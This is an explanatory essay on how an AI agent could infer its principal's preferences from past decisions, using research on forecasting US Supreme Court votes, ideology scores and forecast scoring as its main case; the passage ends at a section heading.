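# Inferring a principal's values from past decisions: lessons from forecasting judges' votes

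## Why judges are a test case, and how a forecast is scored

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as booking travel, answering letters or sorting applications, with little or no supervision. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. A principal's instructions never cover every case, so the agent eventually has to guess what the principal would decide.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't think to mention. This can happen even if the agent has no wishes of its own, because people cannot put all their preferences into words. One remedy is to ask them for better instructions, and another is to let the agent study their past choices. The paper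 compares the two, with people who write a prompt for an agent that will later choose between lotteries for them. Someone who can state their preferences precisely may do better with the prompt.

Past choices are an easy guide when the new case looks like the old ones. The harder matter is the novel case, which differs from everything in the record in a way that might matter to the decision. (The record here means the principal's past decisions, with the facts of each case and any reasons the principal gave.)

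Doctors and families have long faced a version of this problem. When a patient loses the capacity to make treatment decisions, a surrogate, often a relative, decides instead. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the relative should decide as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that relatives often guess wrong. It is hard to measure how often they do, because nobody can find out what an incapacitated patient wants at the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers instead ask patients what they would want in an imagined illness and ask relatives to predict the answer. Sixteen such studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Even a relative who predicted every answer correctly could be wrong about what the patient would want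 when actually ill.

Forecasts about judges do not have this defect. The case is real, the judge decides it, and the decision arrives after the forecast.

### The Supreme Court and its record

Most of the forecasting work concerns the US Supreme Court, which has nine justices who typically serve for life. Most of its cases are appeals from lower courts, and the Court chooses which of them to hear. The losing party files a petition, and four justices must vote to accept it, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. Few petitions succeed. The Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings, 73 argued cases and 56 signed opinions for October Term 2024, the working year that began in October 2024.

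After the Court accepts a case, both sides file written arguments. Their lawyers then appear before the justices for about half an hour each and spend most of that time answering questions. The justices vote in private to affirm (leave standing) or reverse (overturn) the lower court's decision. If the vote is tied, the decision stands. Otherwise, one justice on the winning side writes the majority opinion, which gives the Court's reasons. A justice who accepts the result but not the reasoning may write a concurring opinion, and one who rejects the result may write a dissent.

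So each justice leaves a long series of dated decisions, many with pages of explanation, on problems that other people chose to bring. Researchers rarely have to assemble this material themselves, because the Supreme Court Database holds more than two hundred pieces of information about each case from the Court's founding onward, including the parties, the court below, the legal provisions at issue and the justices' votes. Each term also adds new cases on which to test forecasts. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, counts 59 cases heard in the term that ended on June 30, 2026.

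Researchers who forecast votes usually reduce each one to reverse or affirm, which loses detail. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma*, a 2025 death-penalty case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined one part of the majority opinion and several parts of the dissent, and also wrote separately, but a two-way code has to put her on one side. *Supreme Court Database, Version 2025 Release 1* (Spaeth, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that records up to two sets of votes for the rare cases in which the justices form more than one coalition on a single issue. Most forecasters ignore such refinements. The loss seems tolerable as long as one remembers that a correct forecast of "reverse" may give little information about what the justice held.

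Supreme Court justices are in some ways unusually hard principals to forecast. Stiglitz (2026) gives the reasons in *The Predictable Court*, a study built around a language model that he trained to predict votes. The Court sits at the top of the hierarchy and gets the disputes in which good legal arguments conflict. It often makes new law when it could have followed existing law. A justice who leans one way may change position to keep an alliance with a colleague. Data are also limited. The fifteen or so terms since Justice Elena Kagan joined in 2010 yield about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes, and older cases are less informative about the present Court.

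In other ways the justices are easier to predict than most people. They explain their decisions at length and in public, and they have a professional duty to be consistent with earlier decisions. Hardly anyone who delegates work to an AI agent leaves a record like that. Success with judges would therefore show what is possible with a good record. An ordinary principal with a thin record might be much harder to predict, even on simpler cases.

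### Law, policy preference and strategy

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about what drives a judge's vote, and three of their accounts matter for forecasting.

According to the strong form of legalism, judges use politically neutral methods to find the meaning of legal rules, then apply it. A forecaster who believed this would study statutes and past decisions and care little about which judge was sitting.

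In the attitudinal model, justices vote according to their ideological attitudes towards the facts of the case. *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model Revisited* (2002) attributes William Rehnquist's votes to his being extremely conservative and Thurgood Marshall's to his being extremely liberal.

In *Strategic Accounts of Judging*, Epstein and Knight defend the view that judges have goals but know that reaching them depends on what colleagues, other courts, politicians and the public will do. On this strategic account, a justice may vote for something other than her first choice because her first choice would fail.

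The accounts overlap in practice, and a single vote is seldom enough to distinguish them. But the frequency of unanimous decisions counts against the crudest reading of the attitudinal model. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) reports that the justices decided 42% of that term's cases unanimously, close to the twenty-term average of 44.5%. Only 9% of cases split six to three with the three liberal justices in dissent. Ideology may still explain a good part of the disagreement on the Court.

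### Scoring a forecast

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the director of a charitable foundation has decided 200 grant requests, approving 130 and refusing 70. An AI assistant reads her incoming requests, and she would like it to handle some of them without her. The same three accounts could apply to her decisions. She may be following the foundation's written rules, her own priorities, or her sense of what the board will tolerate.

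Suppose the assistant forecasts all 200 decisions without having seen them and gets 158 right. Its accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, is 158/200, or 79%. A forecaster who always predicted approval would be right 130 times, or 65% of the time. This is the base rate, the frequency of the most common decision, and a forecaster can reach it without considering the individual cases.

A fairer measure asks how many of the rubber stamp's mistakes the assistant avoids. Always predicting approval makes 70 errors. The assistant makes 42. It has removed 28 of the 70, or 40%. In general the share of errors removed is

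(accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate),

which for the assistant is (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.40.

The Supreme Court has nearly the same base rate. The justices mostly take cases that some of them think the lower court got wrong, so most decisions are reversals. Truscott and Feldman count 44 reversals among 59 decisions on cases from the federal appeals courts in October Term 2024. Stiglitz calculates that a forecaster who always predicted a vote to reverse would have been right about 65% of individual votes that term. Any accuracy figure for the Court has to be compared with this baseline, including the 70 to 80% that the better recent forecasters reach.

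Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a forecaster makes. Suppose the assistant predicts approval for 150 requests, of which the director approved 119, and refusal for 50, of which she refused 39. The 119 and 39 add up to the 158 correct forecasts. Acting alone, the assistant would have funded 31 projects that she turned down and turned down 11 that she funded. It predicted only 39 of her 70 refusals. Always predicting approval would miss all 70 and still be 65% accurate. To account for such mistakes, Stiglitz also reports the F1 score. For each kind of decision, it combines the share of forecasts of that decision that were right with the share of actual decisions of that kind that the forecaster predicted. Averaged over the two kinds of vote, always predicting reversal earns an F1 of 0.40 out of 1.

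Both measures score a confident forecast and a hesitant one the same way. An agent that must choose between acting and asking needs to know how confident the forecast is, so the forecast should be a probability. The usual score for such forecasts, the Brier score, comes from a meteorology paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of approval and the outcome, counted as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

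Take a forecaster who knows only the base rate and gives every request a 0.65 chance of approval. On each of the 130 approvals the squared error is (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225, and on each of the 70 refusals it is 0.65² = 0.4225. The average is

(130 × 0.1225 + 70 × 0.4225) / 200 = 0.2275.

This is the score for an assistant to beat. A forecaster who predicted approval with certainty every time would do much worse, scoring 0.35, because each of the 70 refusals would count as an error of 1.

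Squaring the error gives a forecaster reason to state the probability it actually arrived at. Suppose a request has a chance *q* of approval and the forecaster states *p*. The expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot change, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. So a forecaster gains nothing, on average, by exaggerating or hedging.

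Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Imagine that the assistant uses four levels of confidence:

| Stated chance of approval | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

At every level the share of approvals equals the stated chance, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated on these requests. If it predicts approval whenever the chance is above one half, it gets the same 158 right as before. Its Brier score is 0.153.

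Suppose a second assistant makes the same 200 calls, 158 of them correct, but states each with complete certainty. It is as accurate as the first, but its Brier score is different. It has an error of 1 on each of its 42 mistakes, so it scores 42/200 = 0.21, hardly better than the forecaster who knew only the base rate. To measure calibration alone, Stiglitz uses the expected calibration error. He sorts forecasts into ten bands of probability, measures the gap in each band between the average forecast and how often the outcome occurred, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts.

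| Forecaster | Correct out of 200 | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain approval every time | 130 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.65 every time | 130 | 0.2275 | 0 |
| Assistant, always certain | 158 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Assistant, four levels | 158 | 0.153 | 0 |

The forecaster in the second row of the table gives every request a 0.65 chance of approval. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish likely approvals from unlikely ones. Good calibration is useful only in a forecaster that can also do this, so it is best to look at the Brier score as well.

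### Why the test cases must come later

The example so far has assumed that the assistant had not seen the decisions it was forecasting. When the decisions are already on record, the standard way to ensure this is to divide the record, build the forecaster on one part (the training cases) and score it on the other (the test cases). In many fields, researchers shuffle the cases and divide them at random. If the decision-maker's circumstances change over time, shuffling overstates the forecaster's accuracy.

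Suppose the foundation's investments lost a fifth of their value after the director's 150th request, and she began refusing multi-year projects that she would once have approved. If we shuffle all 200 requests, train the assistant on 150 and test it on the other 50, about 37 of the training requests will date from after the loss. The assistant learns the new habit from those, then "predicts" it in the dozen or so post-loss requests in the test set. But right after the loss, when a forecast would have been useful, there were no such examples to learn from. If the assistant instead trains on the first 150 requests and is tested on the last 50, it will probably miss the change and score worse, but that score is a more accurate measure of how well it could have forecast her decisions at the time.

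The same thing happens on the Court. Cases within a term share what Stiglitz calls common shocks, such as the executive's posture towards the Court, the public mood, and relations among the justices. A model trained on half of a term's cases has already learned some of the effects of these shocks when it is tested on the other half. Stiglitz therefore trained his model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and kept the later 2024 term out of training, as a held-out term.

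A single cut in time is the simplest design, but the cut can also move with each case. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether language models can follow a judge's legal outlook. For each target case, it builds a new description of the judge from earlier opinions only. Applied to the director, this method would forecast request 51 from the first 50, request 52 from the first 51, and so on, yielding 150 test cases instead of 50.

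Dates alone do not stop every leak, because the file on a case may contain traces of its outcome. If the foundation's staff attach a payment form to each approved request, an assistant that reads whole folders will score well just by detecting the form. The time the Court takes to decide is a subtler trace, since a divided Court tends to take longer. Stiglitz's forecaster has to make its prediction when oral argument ends, and he leaves the date of decision out of its inputs. Language models bring a further risk, because their training text may include the opinion in the case being predicted. The prompt in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* tells the model not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome. The instruction is sensible, but nobody can be sure that the model followed it. A case decided after the model's training text ends is much safer evidence.

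Even a clean test covers only one period, and in the next a new justice may join the court or a previously uncontroversial area of law may become partisan. The test may also be small, as in Stiglitz's test term, which had fewer than sixty cases. With 50 test requests, an assistant whose true accuracy is 79% could easily get anywhere from 34 to 45 right by chance, and at 34 it would look barely better than always predicting approval. The base rate can also change. If the director approved only half of the last 50 requests, always predicting approval would score 50% on the test, and an assistant that scored 65% would have learned something after all.

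### What she will decide, what she would decide on reflection, and what she values

These scores all measure how well a forecast predicts what the principal will actually decide. That is one of three targets, and an assistant that aims for it may miss the other two.

Late on a Friday, with thirty requests still to read, the director refuses an application from a rural clinic because it arrived two days after the deadline. An assistant that forecast a refusal was right. But she would have approved the application if someone had brought it back on Monday and told her that a flood had cut the clinic off that week. The second target is what she would decide after reflection, knowing the facts. The third is what she values, perhaps that people far from a hospital should get care and that all applicants should face the same rules. Those values underlie her decision about the clinic, and they also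 bear on questions that no grant request has raised.

The first two targets are closer together for the justices than for the director. Before she votes, a justice has read the written arguments, questioned the lawyers, talked with her clerks and heard from eight colleagues, and she can still change her mind afterward. According to U.S. Courts, a draft dissent in a close case will on rare occasions become the majority opinion because one or more justices switch sides after reading the drafts. Forecasters predict the final vote, which comes after a good deal of reflection. A forecaster that did well on the Court might therefore be a worse guide to the director's considered view if most of its evidence came from decisions she made on Fridays.

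Medical ethics makes a related distinction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. The moral claim does not follow from the answer to the factual question. An assistant may be quite sure that the director would refuse the clinic and still have reason to return the file to her. Medicine also has a rival standard, the patient's best interests. As *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes it, the surrogate picks whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. An assistant that applied this standard to the director would no longer be trying to decide as she would.

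Values are the hardest of the three to check. In *The Strategic Analysis of Judicial Behavior*, Epstein and Weinshall warn researchers to identify a judge's goals independently of her behaviour, because otherwise they can always claim that her goal was to do exactly what she did. Epstein and Knight once argued that policy was the paramount goal of Supreme Court justices, but later wrote that they had been at least partly wrong and that policy may not even be the dominant goal for many judges. The public record of votes had not settled the question, because different values can produce the same votes. The director's next decision will show whether a forecast of it was right, and someone can learn her considered view by bringing the case back to her, but no such event will settle what her values are.

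## Predicting votes from an ideology score

An ideology score is a number that places a judge on a scale from liberal to conservative. It is the briefest description of a judge that a forecaster can use, and it tells researchers roughly what the phrase "a conservative justice" tells newspaper readers. Researchers can build the score from what other people wrote about a judge before she joined the court, or from her votes since.

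### A score from newspaper editorials

Supporters of the attitudinal model often measured justices' attitudes by counting their votes, so it was circular to explain the votes by the attitudes.

Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover's *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (1989) avoided the circularity of predicting justices' votes from an ideology score based on those same votes. It scored each justice using editorials that four newspapers, two liberal and two conservative, had printed between the nomination and the Senate's confirmation vote. The editorial writers had no Supreme Court votes to go on, except when a president promoted a sitting justice. The score runs from −1, if the editorials unanimously described the nominee as conservative, to +1, if they unanimously described the nominee as liberal.

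Segal and Cover compared these scores with the share of liberal votes each justice later cast in civil-liberties cases, which include criminal procedure, civil rights, free speech and privacy. A liberal vote in these cases usually favours the accused or the person claiming the right. For justices appointed between 1953 and 1988, the correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the scores and voting shares lay on a straight line. A linear fit to the scores therefore accounts for 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation in voting shares among justices.

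Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, extended the work to eleven earlier justices, two newer ones and a second kind of case, economic disputes such as those over unions and business regulation. The scores predicted less well outside the original territory:

| Presidents who appointed the justices | Cases | Correlation | Typical error, in percentage points |
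|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, Truman | Civil liberties | 0.47 | 19.2 |
| Roosevelt, Truman | Economic | 0.31 | 16.3 |
| Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush | Civil liberties | 0.80 | 13.5 |
| Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush | Economic | 0.61 | 9.9 |

(The errors are smaller in economic cases because the justices differed less from one another there, so there was less to get wrong.)

Much of the error in predicting the early justices' votes comes from two men, William O. Douglas and Robert Jackson. Douglas had run the Securities and Exchange Commission so fairly that even the *Wall Street Journal* wrote of him in moderate terms, and he scored 0.46. He then cast 88% of his civil-liberties votes in the liberal direction, when the scores implied 54%. Jackson got a perfect liberal score of 1.00, largely because of two editorial remarks about his loyalty to Roosevelt's New Deal. He voted liberally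 40% of the time, against a predicted 66%. Without these two, the correlation for civil liberties rises from 0.47 to 0.72, but dropping them just because they fit badly is hard to justify. Editorials in the 1930s and 1940s were mostly about the economy and rarely discussed civil liberties, so the writers might have judged a nominee's economic views correctly and still have had little idea how he would treat a criminal defendant.

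Even in the period when the scores worked best, they could miss a justice completely. For the later justices, the line that Segal and colleagues fitted is

liberal share of civil-liberties votes = 51.6 + 24.7 × score.

Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, both appointed by Richard Nixon, had the same score of −0.77, so the equation predicts about 33% for both. The actual figures were 30% for Burger and 52% for Blackmun.

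These correlations also concern whole careers. A forecast of the share of a justice's votes that will be liberal can be right and still give little help with the next case. From editorials about Stephen Breyer, who joined the Court after the data ended, Segal and colleagues predicted that he would cast 50.4% of his civil-liberties votes in the liberal direction. Even if that turned out to be exactly right, a forecaster who knew nothing else would have almost no reason to predict a liberal vote rather than a conservative one in any particular case.

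### A score from the votes

The other approach builds the score from votes, despite the circularity. In *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Martin and Quinn (2002) assume that justices and policies all have positions on one line. Liberals are at the negative end, the reverse of Segal and Cover's scale. In each case, the justices choose between a policy at position *x*ₐ, which will hold if they affirm the lower court's decision, and one at *x*ᵣ, which will hold if they reverse it. A justice tends to prefer the policy nearer her own position θ, called her ideal point.

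If she dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from her, her preference for reversing is

(θ − *x*ₐ)² − (θ − *x*ᵣ)² = (*x*ₐ² − *x*ᵣ²) + 2(*x*ᵣ − *x*ₐ)θ.

The term in the first bracket on the right, and the number that multiplies θ, depend only on the case. Call them *a* and *b*. Add some random variation, since justices don't always vote for the nearer policy, and the probability of a vote to reverse is

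Φ(*a* + *b*θ).

Φ turns any number x into a probability, the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. Φ(0) is 0.5, and large positive numbers give probabilities near 1.

Suppose affirming would leave policy at 0.25 and reversing would move it rightward to 0.75. Then *a* = 0.0625 − 0.5625 = −0.5 and *b* = 2 × 0.5 = 1. A liberal justice at θ = −1 votes to reverse with probability Φ(−1.5), or 0.07. For a conservative at θ = 1.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. A justice at θ = 0.5, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to affirm or reverse.

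θ, *a* and *b* can't be observed directly, so Martin and Quinn estimated them together from the votes of 29 justices in 3,450 divided cases between 1953 and 1999. They looked for values that were plausible given all the votes and some starting assumptions. The votes alone can't determine which end of the line is liberal, because the model would fit them equally well if every θ and every *b* changed sign, which would put William Rehnquist at the liberal end. The starting assumptions therefore included roughly where a few justices belong.

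Martin and Quinn also assume that a justice's position follows a random walk, so her position in one term is her position in the previous term plus a random step. This is a compromise between giving her a single position for her whole career and estimating each term separately. Her estimated position can drift over time, but a handful of odd votes in one term won't move it across the scale.

Martin and Quinn left out unanimous cases. When all nine justices vote the same way, their votes don't distinguish one justice from another, and the estimate of *a* goes to infinity. Martin and Quinn also suspected that unanimity often comes from a concern for the Court's legitimacy, which their model doesn't represent. These are good reasons to exclude unanimous cases when measuring ideology. But forecasters also have to predict unanimous decisions, which made up more than two in five decisions in October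 Term 2024, and the scores describe how justices behave when they disagree.

### Why the score alone cannot give the vote

In a decided case, the votes themselves are evidence about *a* and *b*. In a new case there are no votes yet, so both are unknown, and the forecast depends on them at least as much as on the justice. The same two justices, with the same two scores, could face any of these:

| Case | *a* | *b* | Chance that θ = −1 reverses | Chance that θ = 1.5 reverses |
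|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal would move the law to the right | −0.5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Reversal would move the law to the left | −0.5 | −1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Nearly everyone thinks the lower court was wrong | 2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Averaging over the kinds of case that might come up would get round this, but it can give justices on opposite sides of the Court the same forecast. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is as likely to be 1 as −1, because the Court reviews liberal and conservative rulings equally often. For a justice at θ = 1, the chance of a vote to reverse is the average of Φ(1.4), which is 0.92, and Φ(−0.6), which is 0.27, or 0.60. For a justice at θ = −1, the two probabilities swap and the average is again 0.60, which is close to the base rate.

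Predicting a vote therefore requires looking at the case. The direction of the lower court's ruling is often enough to determine the sign of *b*. The size of *b* is harder to guess because it depends on how far the dispute will divide the justices along political lines. Models trained on features of past cases are designed to estimate both. The ideology score adds a guess about which justices will vote together if the Court divides.

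An ideology score based on votes is itself a summary of case history, with one number per justice per term. The website Martin-Quinn Scores, for example, publishes new estimates each year from the votes in the Supreme Court Database. When a study compares such a score with a forecaster trained on the full record to see whether ideology or case history predicts votes better, it is partly comparing a short summary with a long one of the same material.

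The model estimates all terms together, so a justice's published score for 2015 partly reflects how she voted in 2015 and afterwards. A fair test of forecasts for that year would use scores estimated only from votes up to 2014.

### How well scores predict

Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, asked how well a justice's votes can be predicted before she has cast any. They combined the newspaper score with a political one. For a nominee who had sat in Congress, the political score came from her roll-call votes. For most others, it came from the positions of the president who nominated them, or of the politicians behind an earlier appointment to an appeals court. They checked how closely the combination matched the justice's Martin–Quinn score in her first year on the Court and over longer periods. The figures below are the share of the variation among justices that each predictor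 explains, with a small correction for sample size.

| Martin–Quinn score to be predicted | Newspaper score alone, 1937–2005 | Combined score, 1937–2005 | Combined score, nominees of 1937–1957 | Combined score, nominees of 1958–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| First five years | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| First ten years | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Whole career | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

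Cameron and Park suggest that the jump after 1957 came from a change in the sort of person presidents chose. Fewer than half of the earlier nominees were professional judges, compared with 78% of the later ones, and someone who has already ruled on abortion or the death penalty has given a fair indication of how she will rule on those issues again. If this is right, the scores that were supposed to be independent of judging have come to depend on it, because the editorial writers and the White House were both reading nominees' past decisions in lower courts.

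A figure of 0.87 is impressive, but it comes from 21 appointments and measures how well a line fits the same justices the researchers used to calculate it. Cameron and Park also forecast scores for two newcomers they had left out of the calculation, John Roberts and Samuel Alito. Their forecasts for the two justices' first five years were nearly identical, at 1.92 and 1.90 on the Martin–Quinn scale. Roberts has since proved much more moderate than Alito.

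Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. For justices nominated after 1957, the combined score accounted for 71% of the variation in liberal voting on economic cases, 67% on civil liberties, 31% on federalism (the division of power between Washington and the states), and none on tax. Most tax disputes may have no liberal or conservative side, in which case improving the score would not help.

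Most lower-court judges never get an editorial, so Cope's *An Expert-Sourced Measure of Judicial Ideology* uses lawyers' comments instead. The *Almanac of the Federal Judiciary*, a commercial reference work, has surveyed lawyers about federal judges since 1985, usually interviewing eight to ten who have appeared before the judge. Cope collected the phrases that recur in their comments on appeals-court judges and had three law students rate each phrase from −3 (extremely liberal) to 3 (extremely conservative). A computer program then scored the comments, counting only the longest phrase when one contains another, so that "not a particularly harsh sentencer" isn't counted as "harsh sentencer".

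These scores correlate only moderately with the older measures: 0.66 with the party of the appointing president and 0.59 with a score based on law clerks' political donations. They predict case outcomes better than either. Cope tested them on judges' votes in 414 cases that appeals courts heard with a full bench instead of the usual panel of three. Given a random pair of votes, one liberal and one conservative, the scores ranked the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

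Cope also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the lawyers' comments and assign the scores directly. The result was nearly the same, 0.730 against 0.734, and a simpler method that used only two-word phrases reached 0.724. A better reading of the same comments therefore seems unlikely to improve the forecasts much. The limit may come from reducing each judge to one number.

### Drift

According to Martin and Quinn, most researchers used to think that justices voted consistently throughout their careers. Lee Epstein and colleagues challenged this in 1998, when they found changes in nine of the sixteen justices they studied. Martin and Quinn objected that their method, which tracked the percentage of liberal votes, could confuse a change in the justice with a change in the cases. Using a model that estimates the cases and the justices together, Martin and Quinn also found that many justices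 changed.

The decline down each column of Cameron and Park's results is roughly what drift would produce. The same information accounts for 87% of the variation in a modern justice's first year and 53% over a whole career.

Some apparent drift comes from changes in the docket, the set of cases the Court has to decide. Cameron and Park describe Stanley Reed, a Roosevelt appointee who reliably supported a strong federal government. In the late 1930s the major disputes were about economic regulation, and Reed looked liberal. During the war and the early Cold War they were more often about national security, where supporting the government made him look conservative. Reed could have appeared to shift in this way without changing his mind about anything.

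A related limitation of the Martin–Quinn model is that votes alone cannot show whether the whole Court has moved to the right or received a different set of cases. If all nine justices moved to the right by an amount *c* in a single term, every θ would rise by *c*, but subtracting *b* × *c* from every *a* would leave each probability Φ(*a* + *b*θ) unchanged. Only the model's starting assumptions about how fast justices move and what cases are like can separate the two explanations. The scores are much better at showing that one justice has moved relative to her colleagues.

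An AI assistant would have the same difficulty with the foundation director. If she approves fewer requests this year, she may have become stricter, or the applications may have become worse.

### What one line leaves out

Before Martin and Quinn, researchers had often found more than one dimension in the Court's votes. Glendon Schubert's *The Judicial Mind* (1965) identified separate scales for political and economic liberalism. In 1976, David Rohde and Harold Spaeth found three dimensions, which they called freedom, equality and New Dealism. Martin and Quinn used one dimension but noted that their model could easily include more. Profiles drawn from judges' written opinions have even more dimensions.

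Two recent cases show how placing justices on a single left-right line can fail to predict their votes. Isgur, in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, compares Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch, who attended the same high school, clerked for the same justice in the same term, and joined the Court as Donald Trump's nominees within two years of each other. In *Trump v. Illinois*, which concerned the president's control of the National Guard, Kavanaugh voted against Trump and Gorsuch voted for him. In *Learning Resources*, on Trump's worldwide tariffs, each switched sides. Trump lost both cases six to three, and each of the other seven justices took the same side both times.

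The first case fits on a line only if Kavanaugh is to the left of Gorsuch, and the second only if he is to the right. The model therefore has to treat one of the votes as random variation, whereas a lawyer would look for a reason in the two justices' views on tariffs and troops. Isgur, who edits the court news site SCOTUSblog, reports that the pair agreed in only half of the closely divided cases in 2025.

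Appeals-court judges raise the same problem. When Cope plotted lawyers' comments on Richard Posner, the comments fell into two clumps, one around "moderate" and the other around "conservative". Posner had a libertarian streak that put him on the left on some social issues. His average score falls between the two clumps, where few of the lawyers who knew his work would have put him.

Scholars also disagree about what the line measures. Ward Farnsworth, a legal scholar, objected in 2007 that the Martin–Quinn model uses only votes to affirm or reverse and has no information about what the decisions did, so matching its scale to real policies is guesswork. In *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (2010), Daniel Ho and the scale's co-inventor Kevin Quinn accepted much of this. They argued that the scale matches the usual picture of the Court's left and right but may reflect differences in legal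 method as much as in politics. For instance, justices who disagree about how closely to follow a statute's wording could end up far apart on the scale even if they wanted the same policies.

In the original paper, Martin and Quinn wrote that someone who accepts the attitudinal model can read the estimates as justices' true preferences. Someone who thinks justices vote strategically should read them as a summary of the justices' behavior, which could change when their colleagues do. The calculation is the same under both readings. The choice between them may not matter much for forecasting next month's vote, but it matters a great deal for inferring a judge's values from the score.

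### Language models and the ideological split

Large language models are trained on a vast amount of commentary on the justices, so they already have something like an ideology score for each justice when given a new case. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case the Court decided after full argument in October Term 2025. All four were released before that term began, so the decisions could not have been in their training text.

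The models were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual accuracy measures overstated their performance. Much of their success in predicting individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment and had little to do with legal analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

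A forecaster can get most votes right and still misunderstand many of the cases. Suppose it predicts that each of ten cases will divide the Court six to three, conservatives against liberals, and correctly guesses which side the conservatives will take. Five cases do divide that way, and the forecaster gets all 45 votes right. The other five are unanimous, so in each it gets the six conservatives right and the three liberals wrong, for 30 votes out of 45. Overall it correctly predicts 75 of 90 votes, or 83%, and the winner of every case, even though it wrongly predicted an ideological split in half of them.

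Isgur measured the bias in a rougher test on the previous term. She gave the written arguments in each case to one popular model, which she doesn't name. It predicted that 21% of the cases would be unanimous and 42% would split six to three. The actual figures were 42% and 15%. One informal trial is weak evidence by itself, but Stillwell and Harrington found the same tendency in four models and a different set of cases.

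Isgur blames the press. She cites a study which found that the use of words such as "liberal" and "Republican" in coverage of the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023, and she suggests that models reproduce the patterns in their training text. This is plausible, because unanimous rulings on subjects such as bankruptcy procedure get little coverage. The training text would therefore overstate how often the justices divide, as Martin–Quinn scores do by leaving out unanimous cases.

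A case's political salience is a poor guide to how the justices will vote. The administration lost *Trump v. Barbara*, the highly political 2026 case on the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, and members of both ideological blocs supported the judgment (Feldman 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). Feldman also warns that a forecaster can predict most of the votes in a case correctly and still get the winner wrong if the errors fall on the justices in the middle. An ideology score is least informative for those justices.

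The more capable models released since Stillwell and Harrington's test may be better at spotting the technical question that will let nine justices agree. To find out, researchers should count how often a model predicts unanimity as well as how many votes it gets right.

### An assistant that knows only a label

Suppose the foundation's AI assistant knows nothing about the director except that a board member calls her cautious. The label has the same role as θ, and each grant request has its own *a* and *b*. Caution might matter a great deal when an untested charity asks for three years of money in advance, but it has little bearing on whether she would pay for a school's new roof.

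The assistant should also ask what the board member meant by "cautious". The board member is comparing her with someone, perhaps a reckless predecessor. Cope gives a similar warning about the word "moderate", whose meaning among lawyers may have shifted between 1990 and 2010. If the board member has only watched her manage the endowment, the label may predict her grants poorly, just as Robert Jackson's support for the New Deal poorly predicted his votes on civil liberties.

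Even an accurate label, such as "cautious", can make predictions worse if the assistant applies it too widely. Suppose that 40 of the director's 200 requests were risky and she refused 30 of them. She approved 120 of the other 160 and refused 40 for reasons unconnected with caution. An assistant that refused all the risky requests and approved the rest would match her decisions 150 times, or 75%, compared with 65% for always predicting approval. Now suppose the assistant also mistakes half of the ordinary requests for risky ones, more or less at random, and refuses them. It would still be right about 30 of the risky requests but, on average, only 80 of the ordinary ones. Its accuracy would fall to 55%, which is lower than if it had never been given the label and had always predicted approval.

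## Predicting votes from the record of past cases

An assistant told only that the foundation director was cautious would match 150 of her 200 decisions if it could tell which requests were risky. Her past decisions may reveal other habits. Suppose 24 of the 160 ordinary requests arrived after the deadline and she refused 18 of those. A forecaster that predicts she will refuse risky or late requests and approve the rest would be right 30 + 18 + 114 = 162 times, or 81%.

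A sequence of questions like this is called a classification tree. A program builds one by trying every available question about the cases and keeping the one that best separates approvals from refusals. It then does the same within each of the two groups, and so on. Without a limit on splitting, it ends up with tiny groups that reflect accidents of the training cases. The 81% therefore overstates how well the tree would predict new requests, since it was scored on the requests used to build it.

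### Six facts about a case

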